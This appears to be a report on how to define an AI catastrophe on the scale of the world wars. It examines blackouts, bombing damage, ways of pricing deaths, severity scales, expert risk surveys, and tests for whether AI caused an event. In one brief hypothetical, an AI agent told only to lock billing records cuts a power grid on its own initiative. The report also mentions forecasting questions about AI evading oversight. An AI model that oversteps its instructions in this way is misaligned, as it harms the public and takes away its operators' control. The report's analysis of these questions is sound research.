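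In 2018, an American advisory council defined a catastrophic power outage as one that lasts weeks or months and affects several states and tens of millions of people, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018). *Business Blackout*, a scenario published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes malicious software that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The estimated cost to the American economy ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

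| Event or scenario | People without power | Time assumed | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | About 675,000 | 6 hours | 4 million |
| Cuba, March 2026 | 10 million | 29 hours | 290 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | 10 hours | 550 million |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017–18 | About 3.4 million | Six months, with gradual repair | 10 billion |
| British grid failure (scenario) | 67 million | 7 days | 11 billion |
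| American "catastrophic" outage (illustration) | 30 million | 30 days | 22 billion |
| *Business Blackout* (scenario) | 93 million | 14 days | 31 billion |
| A tenth of humanity (hypothetical) | 830 million | Six months | 3.6 trillion |

The totals for the three scenarios are rough, and those for Britain and *Business Blackout* are probably too high because they assume nobody gets power back early. Even so, the outage that the British government calls catastrophic is about the size of Hurricane Maria's. The hypothetical outage in the last row, which might be comparable to a world war, is more than 100 times as large as any of the three scenarios.

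Official severity ratings for other services also start far below the scale of a world war. The British register has new entries for cyberattacks on data centres and on a water company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that both are rated "moderate", a level that allows for up to 200 deaths, four times the number in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

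### Disabled software and destroyed equipment

Software failures can spread worldwide in an hour, but companies can often repair them in days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected systems were running again within a week.

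NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military released in 2017, was more destructive because it erased data. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, around a tenth of the $100 billion threshold. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took about ten days.

Broken machinery takes much longer to replace. A large power transformer is usually built to order and can take more than a year to arrive, and a destroyed power station can take several years to rebuild. Six months after Hurricane Maria, 4% of Puerto Rico's electricity customers still had no power.

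An attack on software can also cause physical damage, as with the generators in *Business Blackout*. Just after Christmas 2025, hackers attacked a heat and power plant and several renewable generators in Poland, and Polish officials compared the attempt to arson (TechRound). Estimates of recovery within days also assume that the attacker stops. An AI system that kept finding new ways in could shut down a network again after each repair, and repeated one-day failures might do as much harm as a single outage lasting months.

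A definition should therefore record separately how long people went without a service and how much equipment needs rebuilding. Two three-week outages could cause the same number of person-hours without power, but one might end when engineers restored a backup, while the other might leave a country short of electricity for years.

### What bombing did to cities, railways and power

The most thorough record of wartime destruction is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. From late 1944, more than a thousand staff inspected bombed cities and factories in Germany, collected company records and questioned officials. A second team later did the same in Japan.

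The survey estimated that bombing destroyed or badly damaged 3.6 million German homes, about a fifth of the total, and left 7.5 million people homeless. In Japan, bombing destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of the 66 cities attacked, and about 30% of the urban population lost their homes. No blackout or cyberattack has caused destruction on a similar scale.

The survey measured the loss of transport by how much freight the railways still carried. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight wagons a week in August 1944 and about 214,000 by early March 1945, a fall of about three-quarters. The Allied advance was also shrinking the network, but much of the harm came from blocked junctions and stranded coal, which is closer to what a cyberattack might do.

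Electricity was never a main target of the bombing of Germany, and the survey concluded that planners had underestimated how vulnerable the power system was. The Second World War is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an enemy spends years trying to cut off a modern country's electricity.

By autumn 2024, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. Repairs, imports, surviving nuclear plants and scheduled power cuts still kept electricity flowing for part of most days. The Iberian blackout cut off a larger share of supply at its worst moment, but it lasted less than a day.

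The World Bank and its partners estimated the direct damage to Ukraine's buildings and infrastructure at $176 billion by the end of 2024, with 13% of homes damaged or destroyed. They put the cost of recovery and reconstruction at $524 billion over ten years. Anyone setting a monetary threshold would have to specify whether it refers to direct damage or to the cost of recovery and reconstruction.

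Counting only the customers who lost power hides the difference between hacking and bombing. Russian strikes on two energy facilities in March 2026 left nearly 212,000 consumers in the Chernihiv region without power, according to PAC World's *Blackout Watch News* (2026). The hackers cut off slightly more customers in 2015, but the power companies had no bombed equipment to replace. Rhodium Group excluded war damage from its ranking of blackouts, so it doesn't show where Ukraine's losses would rank.

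An AI disaster would be comparable to the world wars in its damage to infrastructure only if it destroyed a large share of the housing, transport or power equipment in several major countries. An attack that only disabled software could be as disruptive as the wars for a time, but it would leave homes, bridges and power stations intact.

### How lost services kill people

Some deaths in a blackout are easy to recognise. Four of the eight reported in Spain and Portugal came from fires or from carbon monoxide, which generators and heaters can release indoors. Deaths are harder to trace to a blackout when they occur because medical devices at home stop working, ambulances arrive late, or care homes lose heating or cooling.

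*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates the death toll by comparing recorded deaths with the number expected without the blackout. The expected number comes from a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 and adjusted for temperature, Covid-19 and public holidays. Spain had about 167 excess deaths over three days (plausible range 28 to 300), compared with seven reported blackout deaths. Portugal had no clear excess.

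Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 excess deaths, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than normal to 319 more. One explanation is that some of the dead were so frail they would have died within days anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Spanish study, found 147 excess deaths over three days, but its range included zero. Researchers have not settled the death toll of a ten-hour blackout, even with good registries.

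A power cut could kill more people by stopping the water supply than by putting out the lights. Pumps and treatment works need electricity, and without them sewage can contaminate drinking water and hospitals cannot keep clean. The 2026 guide to Britain's register raises the failure of water supplies to its highest impact level and warns that outages lasting weeks could overwhelm the usual response and might require evacuation.

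A payment failure would cause harm more slowly, by leaving people unable to buy food or medicine that shops still had. Cash, credit and rationing would help people obtain these goods. In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That is one-sixteenth of the $56 trillion suggested earlier as a threshold for losses comparable to a war's, and the estimate doesn't include deaths.

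Even the death tolls of past long blackouts are disputed. Puerto Rico's government first attributed 64 deaths to Hurricane Maria. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths from official records, and a Harvard team that surveyed households estimated 4,645, with a range of 793 to 8,498. None of these figures separates deaths caused by the blackout from those caused by the storm and its floods.

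By a rough calculation, such outages fall far short of a world war. Spain had about one excess death for every 2.7 million person-hours without power, and Puerto Rico had one for every 3.4 million, using the George Washington University estimate. The similarity may be a coincidence. At one death per three million person-hours, the whole world would have to lose power for five months for ten million people to die. A six-month outage affecting a tenth of humanity would kill 1.2 million.

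The calculation is probably too optimistic for an outage of that size. Spain restored power before food and fuel ran short, and Puerto Rico received supplies and repair crews from the mainland. If no help came, the death rate could rise steeply once stocks ran out, but nobody has observed this in a modern country, so nobody knows by how much.

At the other extreme, a widely repeated claim is that 90% of Americans would die within a year if the national grid collapsed. It gained authority at a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman cited the figure from a novel and the chairman of a federal commission on electromagnetic attacks replied that it was in the right range. The commission published no calculation to support it. The claim depends on assuming that for a year almost nobody could restore local electricity, bring in food or move somewhere that had food.

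### Counting the same harm twice

An outage matters largely because of its consequences. Suppose 30 million people lose power for a month, 7,000 of them die and the country loses $200 billion of output. A definition that adds points for the 22 billion person-hours without power, the deaths and the lost output would count much of the same harm two or three times. A pandemic with the same deaths and economic loss would score lower only because it caused no outage.

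If a power failure stops the water pumps, adding person-hours without water to person-hours without electricity double-counts people who lost both. Counting everyone who lacks at least one essential service avoids this, but it treats someone who has lost only electricity the same as someone who has lost every service.

Cost estimates can also include sales that people only postpone. Gonzales et al. used tax and card-payment records to estimate that Chile's blackout reduced economic activity by $70 million on the day. Extra spending over the next four days offset nearly half of this loss, leaving $36 million. Car sales mostly recovered, while supermarket and pharmacy sales recovered much less. The IEA's estimate of $450 million is more than 12 times the final figure, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of loss.

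Person-hours of lost service are most useful in the first days of a disaster, when grid operators know how many customers have no power but nobody can yet count the dead. Once reliable figures for deaths and economic output exist, they should determine whether the event qualifies. The exception is hardship that neither figure captures, such as 100 million people surviving a year without running water. A definition that included such a case would need a separate threshold for it, with a minimum duration of months.

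## Putting deaths, money and other harms on one scale

A large disaster does several kinds of harm at once, so a definition needs a rule for combining them. Three are in common use:

- An either/or threshold gives each harm measure its own number, and an event qualifies if it passes any of them.
- Conversion turns every harm into one unit, usually money, and adds up the total.
- A severity scale is a table with a column for each kind of harm and a row for each level, such as "severe" or "catastrophic".

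### Either/or thresholds

With an either/or threshold, lawmakers can avoid deciding what a life is worth. Under California's SB 53, for example, a court can check the number of casualties and the cost of the damage separately.

Separate thresholds can miss an event that falls just short on every measure. Under Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of ten million deaths or $10 trillion, a pandemic that killed nine million people and cost $9 trillion would not qualify, but a financial crash that cost $10 trillion and killed nobody would. Smaller thresholds have the same problem. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of SB 53's thresholds. They prefer the European Union's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which set separate thresholds for clients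 affected (10% of users, or 100,000), duration (24 hours), countries affected (two) and cost (€100,000). Using more measures catches more kinds of harm, but an event can still fall just below every threshold.

An obvious repair is to add the fractions:

score = deaths / 10 million + loss / $10 trillion

An event qualifies if it scores at least 1. The pandemic now scores 1.8 and the crash scores 1, which seems a more sensible ranking. But adding deaths to dollars requires an exchange rate. Ten million deaths and $10 trillion each contribute one point, so this formula treats one death as equal to $1 million. The either/or version needs no exchange rate because it never adds the two.

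### The value of a statistical life

Governments already compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. This is the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2025, given in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates every year.

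The $14.2 million figure helps officials decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Crash barriers that cost $50 million would pass the test if they prevented four deaths, valued at $56.8 million in total, but not if they prevented three. The figure isn't the price of any particular person's life, which few people would give up for that amount.

The value of a statistical life was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen since with prices and real incomes. A loss of $1 billion was therefore equivalent to about 110 deaths in 2012 and is equivalent to about 70 now. A law that sets fixed thresholds for both deaths and dollars does not adjust for this change.

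### The prices that paired thresholds imply

If someone used a paired threshold as an exchange rate, the price per casualty would be the money divided by the number of casualties. The last column of the table shows how many deaths the money is equivalent to at the American value of $14.2 million per death.

| Paired threshold | Implied price per casualty | Deaths equivalent to the money |
|---|---|---|
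| 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | $20 million | 70 |
| 100 deaths, or $1 billion | $10 million | 70 |
| 50 deaths, or $100 billion | $2 billion | 7,000 |
| 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion | $1 million | 700,000 |
| 1 million deaths, or $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,000 |

The top row is the pair in the California and New York laws, the second row is from the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, and the bottom row is from the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The highest price is 20,000 times the lowest.

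Someone drafting a threshold can pick a death toll that excludes ordinary accidents, then a sum that excludes ordinary business losses, and never compare the two. The 20,000-fold range in the implied price of a death is therefore not good evidence that some of these people value life more than others. Saeri and colleagues did something like this when they raised their draft financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. People who tested the survey thought the first figure was too low, and some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The change raised the implied price of a death from $10,000 to $100,000, although nobody had changed their mind about the value of a life.

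The spread shows which half of each pair is easier to reach. At the American value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, so the two halves of the Californian pair are roughly balanced. When the threshold is one million deaths or $100 billion, the money is much easier to reach, and an event can qualify by cost while doing about 140 times less harm, at the same value, than one that qualifies by deaths. A probability of "a million deaths or $100 billion" may therefore be mostly a probability of large financial losses. With 50 deaths or $100 billion, the death threshold is the easier one, and the money matters only for disasters that kill fewer than 50 people.

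### Pricing the dead of a world war

Valued at a round $10 million each, the 70 to 85 million deaths of the Second World War come to $700 to $850 trillion, or six to eight years of world output at the 2025 level. At the current American value per death, the total is about $1 quadrillion or more. Both totals exceed the $543.5 trillion that Stix and colleagues gave as the cost of human extinction.

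The method fails at this scale mainly because it multiplies a price for small risks by an enormous number of deaths. At $10 million per death, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth $100 to each person, which most people in rich countries could pay. If the war's death toll were repeated today, each person would face a risk of about 1 in 100. At the same price, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, or more than seven years of the world's average output per head (about $13,400 a year). People would no doubt give up a great deal to avoid such a war, but they could not pay that much.

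The price is also American. The US Department of Transportation raises it as real incomes rise, and the same reasoning would lower it in a poorer country. Scaling it down in proportion to average world output per head gives about $2.1 million per death, or $150 to $180 trillion for all the war's deaths. That adjustment makes some sense for a government deciding how much it can afford to spend on road safety, but in a definition of catastrophe it would make a disaster count for less if it killed poor people.

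Even with an agreed price per death, the total would mostly reflect one kind of harm. The hypothetical war in the section on economic loss cost $60 trillion in lost output. If the deaths add $700 to $850 trillion, lost output makes up only 7 or 8% of the total, and the combined figure is close to a simple death count. At the $50,000 per death that Stix and colleagues used for a pandemic, the war's deaths add only about $4 trillion, and lost output makes up more than 90% of the total. The price chosen therefore largely determines which harm dominates, and nobody has a good way to choose it for deaths on this scale.

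### How the severity scale developed

A severity scale can include harms that nobody knows how to price, such as the loss of democracy, because it does not need a price for each harm. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has ten columns and five levels. It began as a way to sort reports of individual AI incidents, most of them far smaller than a war.

The ten kinds of harm come from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its framework draws on the centre's experience of classifying about 100 incidents and separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm. The tangible kinds are physical injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible kinds are harmful content, unequal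 treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms or privacy.

Hoffmann and Frase's classifiers agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional harm. Hoffmann and Frase left assessing the severity of each harm for later work.

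Simon Mylius, a researcher on AI incidents, supplied the levels. His *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates the severity of each harm. Spot checks suggested that the tool's rating might differ from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents, more often in the columns without numbers. Mylius also does not claim that a given level is equally severe in every column. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a later version with 13 columns, notes that rating single incidents misses harm that builds up across many events, such as workers losing their jobs to automation.

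Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale to ask about the future. Four of its ten columns show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local outage | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
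| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

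If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. This rule makes the table an either/or threshold again, with ten alternatives instead of two. It also works only if a given level is equally severe in every column, which Mylius had declined to claim.

The casualty and money thresholds are plainly not equal. At the line between "substantial" and "severe", 100 casualties are paired with $100 million, or $1 million per casualty. At the top of "severe", a million deaths are paired with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Taken literally, the example of several countries without power would make the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal a catastrophe. Hurricane Maria's $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico fits no level, because raising the catastrophic threshold left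 a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the study in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Most worked at universities or other research organisations.

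The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the categories they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each category, the experts spread 100 points across the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

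With no new protections, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, no new protections | With pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
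| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Protections lowered the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Five risks still had a probability of catastrophic harm above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). For all 24 risks, the probability stayed at 5% or more. The description of the protections was deliberately short, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

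The experts also judged that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility for addressing them. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice when experts could name any three risks as their greatest concerns, with 26.8% choosing them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by severity. Some experts may have worried about harms that the ten columns measured badly.

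Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of what experts believe, rather than as forecasts. An average of 20% could come from four experts who said 5% and one who said 80%, and the panel did disagree sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The experts knew the subject but had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The researchers use 10% only as a reference line, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

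Adding the percentages together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study included no question about the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The average severity scores should also be read with care, because the levels rank harms without measuring their size. An expert who splits the points evenly between "minor" and "catastrophic" gives the same average, 3.5, as one who splits them evenly between "substantial" and "severe". Only the first expert thinks a catastrophe is possible, and gives it a 50% chance.

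### The experts' objections

Some of the experts objected to the scale, and the study's supplement prints their comments. One called the question about unemployment "severely flawed". If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay, and the harm would count as catastrophic. The expert pointed out that this could happen in a future that was good for society overall. They also asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

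Another expert wrote that financial scams using AI already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale contains no such figure, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, so the expert was probably adding up every scam in the period. The question allowed this, because it was about the level of harm that would occur from each risk over five years and did not specify that the harm had to come from a single event. An expert who pictured one enormous attack could therefore have given the same answer as one who pictured millions of small frauds.

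A third expert asked what to compare the harm with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function are less accurate for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the ones that the most likely alternative would have prevented. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get.

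The levels were also so wide that they hid large differences. One expert estimated that AI had added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties to the war in Ukraine by improving drones. The high figure is 100 times the low one, but both are "severe". An expert considering trade wars and armed conflict suggested that the study might need a level above "catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues concede much of this, saying that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If so, the top level covers harms ranging from a year of unemployment among software engineers to something worse than the Second World War.

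### Adding across the columns

Using only the highest level also ignores harm in every other column. Gomez and colleagues had this problem when they tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. In one of their ten cases, people used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised fake images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another case, on psychological harm from chatbots, used OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both cases reached level 3 in several columns but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the scores.

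The same thing could happen with a much larger disaster. Suppose an attack on a country killed 900,000 people, cost $9 billion, cut off power to several cities and ended in an authoritarian takeover. It would be rated "severe" in all four columns of the table above, so its overall rating would also be "severe", one level below the rating for the case of the unemployed engineers.

A rule could raise an event to a higher level if it reached level 4 in three or more columns, but this would count much of the harm from a blackout two or three times. It seems better to keep the columns separate and compare the pattern of levels across them with that of a war. The Second World War would reach the top level for deaths, property, infrastructure, financial loss and human rights, while the engineers' case would reach it only for financial loss.

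The levels would be easier to defend if the numbers in each row came from the same event. The thresholds suggested earlier were the deaths of 1% of the people alive, now about 83 million, and a loss of half a year's world output, about $56 trillion. Together they imply a price of roughly $675,000 per death, which nobody chose separately, since it follows from the death toll of the Second World War and the fall in output in the countries it hit hardest. The measure for infrastructure could likewise start from the fifth of German homes that bombing destroyed or badly damaged, and the measure for democratic norms from the share of humanity that lived under occupation. This would not work for every harm, since the war had no obvious equivalent to a worldwide loss of privacy.

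## Deciding what counts as one event and whether AI caused it

The thresholds suggested so far, the deaths of 1% of the people alive and the loss of half a year's world output, apply to a single event. Anyone applying them has to decide which deaths and losses belong to the same event and whether AI caused it.

### How long one event can last

Suppose driverless cars replace human drivers everywhere and kill 100,000 people a year, in crashes that each kill one or two. The table shows how many of those deaths count as one event under different definitions of an event, and which of three thresholds each total reaches.

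| Event boundary | Deaths that count together | 100 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident | 1 or 2 | No | No | No |
| Three days | About 820 | Yes | No | No |
| One year | 100,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five years | 500,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten years | 1 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Forecasters use all of these boundaries except the last. The Manifold prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires a single event that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of damage. No single crash in the example would qualify, although together the cars would kill 100,000 people every year.

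The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini collected about 30 forecasting questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a copy of one of them, adds up all the deaths within a three-day window for which self-driving cars are at fault. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* combines incidents from different AI systems that happen within 365 days. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus allow five years.

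A window can be too long. Road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year, and nobody treats the roughly six million deaths over five years as one event. The driverless cars in the example would save more than a million lives a year, yet they would still reach the threshold of a million deaths after ten years.

Rules based on single incidents miss gradual harm, however large it becomes. One of Samotsvety's forecasters cited an estimate that the collapse of the Soviet Union led to three million excess deaths in Russia over ten years. That is an average of 300,000 a year, well below the group's threshold of one million direct deaths in a year. The threshold also excludes some short disasters, such as the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days.

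A world war is made up of many smaller events. The Second World War killed about 100,000 people every three days on average, and even the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, one of the deadliest air raids ever, killed roughly that number. If a disaster had to kill ten million people within three days, neither world war would qualify. If the window were one year, the Second would qualify, with an average of 12 to 14 million deaths a year, but the First, with about 3.5 to 5 million, would not.

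A five-year window is long enough to cover the whole of the First World War. The Second lasted six years, or eight if it began with Japan's invasion of China in 1937, but it would still pass a threshold of 1% of the world's population killed within five years. At its average death rate, the war killed 58 to 71 million people every five years, and 1% of the people then alive was 23 million.

Historians can treat thousands of battles as one war because the same states keep fighting one another until a surrender or a treaty. Gradual harm from AI has no opening attack or armistice to mark its start and end, and it may come from the products of dozens of companies. Investigators could instead group incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. If one fault in a widely used vision system killed 100,000 people in separate crashes, those deaths would count as one event, but the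 same number of deaths from thousands of unrelated faults would not. The rule's weakness is that almost any two incidents share some cause if the cause is described vaguely enough, for example as "competition between AI companies".

### Causal tests in forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions have used at least five causal tests:

- AI has to be the primary cause. Carlini's question explains this as a matter of who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. If an engineer reviews the design and signs it off, the fault is the engineer's.
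- The disaster would not have happened without AI. Manifold's single-incident question adds that the harm must follow directly from the AI system's decisions, actions or output. A system that served only as a research assistant does not qualify.
- AI has to malfunction. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires a system that behaves unexpectedly. Harm that a person ordered does not count, and neither does harm from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.
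- Misuse by people counts. Another Manifold question, on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, accepts any disaster in which someone uses AI to do the harm, including in a war.
- Obedience does not count. A series of Manifold questions requires AI to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgment, and excludes cases in which it follows orders from an authorised human.

These tests give different results for the hypothetical blackout from the start of this report, in which criminals used an AI agent to break into a dozen power grids and 40,000 people died in the first month. In one version, the criminals ordered the blackout and the agent planned and carried out the intrusion. In another, they told it only to lock the grid companies' billing records for ransom, and it cut the power on its own initiative to force payment.

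| Causal test | Criminals order the blackout | Agent goes beyond its orders |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the primary cause | No, the criminals are at fault | Arguable |
| No disaster without AI | Yes, if they could not have done it themselves | Yes |
| AI malfunctions | No | Yes, unless negligent supervision let it happen |
| Misuse by people counts | Yes | Yes |
| Obedience does not count | No, if the criminals count as "authorised" | Yes |

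The word "authorised" is hard to apply. A criminal who pays for a subscription is an authorised user in the company's records, but one who stole the model is not, even if both give it the same instruction.

Manifold's question on rogue AI excludes any incident whose risks the operators knew about and ignored. If a company learned that its system might kill people and released it anyway, the resulting deaths would not count. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is also limited to uncontrolled behaviour, but it counts a system that evades human oversight and has no stated exception for negligent operators.

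A malfunction test is useful for judging how reliable AI systems are, but it is poorly suited to a comparison with the world wars, because most deaths in those wars resulted from deliberate acts. If a government used AI to kill 20 million people and every system worked perfectly, a malfunction test would count no deaths from AI.

The test of whether the disaster would have happened without AI can be too strict. If the criminals would otherwise have hired human hackers and caused the same blackout a month later, AI was not necessary, even though an AI agent carried out the whole attack. The test can also be too loose, because it would count the internet as a cause of the blackout. As AI spreads, more disasters will pass this test. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe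 without it. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks.

A definition can tighten its test of causation by limiting how long before the event AI's involvement may occur. A Metaculus question about near-extinction requires "substantial involvement of AI within one year prior to the event". That limit would exclude most distant contributions, but it would also exclude a virus that an AI system designed two years before its release.

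Some forecasting questions include no usable test for whether AI caused the deaths. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* covers deaths within three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, commented that the most likely route was someone using AI to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?"

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157, and Just Security, a site on law and security, counts at least 165.

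American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. Senior officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The two allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Much of what went wrong happened years before the war. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, according to Just Security. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Planners relied on images that were seven years old. Pentagon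 investigators blamed the outdated intelligence and images, and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

How much AI contributed is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Human reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

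The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. The Decoder describes it as embedded in Maven and suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role it had (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). When the testing firm Vals later simulated the choice of targets, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly classed a primary school in Iran as military in 69 to 72% of trials (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). The simulation makes it plausible that a model could make such an error, but it is not evidence about what happened in February.

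By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The public does not know for certain whether software or a person first proposed the school, what the reviewers saw, or how long they had to look at it.

The strike counts as an AI-caused event under the broadest tests. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats it as AI-linked harm on the grounds that Maven contributed directly to a lethal strike. An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view. If Maven did help to select the school, the strike would also pass a test that accepts any use of AI in war.

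It would probably fail the malfunction test, because former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. It would probably also fail the obedience test, because authorised personnel were using the systems.

Under the primary-cause test, whether AI caused the strike depends on how much a person's approval counts. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, which would make the strike resemble the bridge that an engineer approved. But an engineer may have weeks to check a bridge, while a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time reviewers have to check targets is "exceedingly small". If any human approval means that AI was not the primary cause, armies could keep every strike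 out of the count by having someone press a button to approve it.

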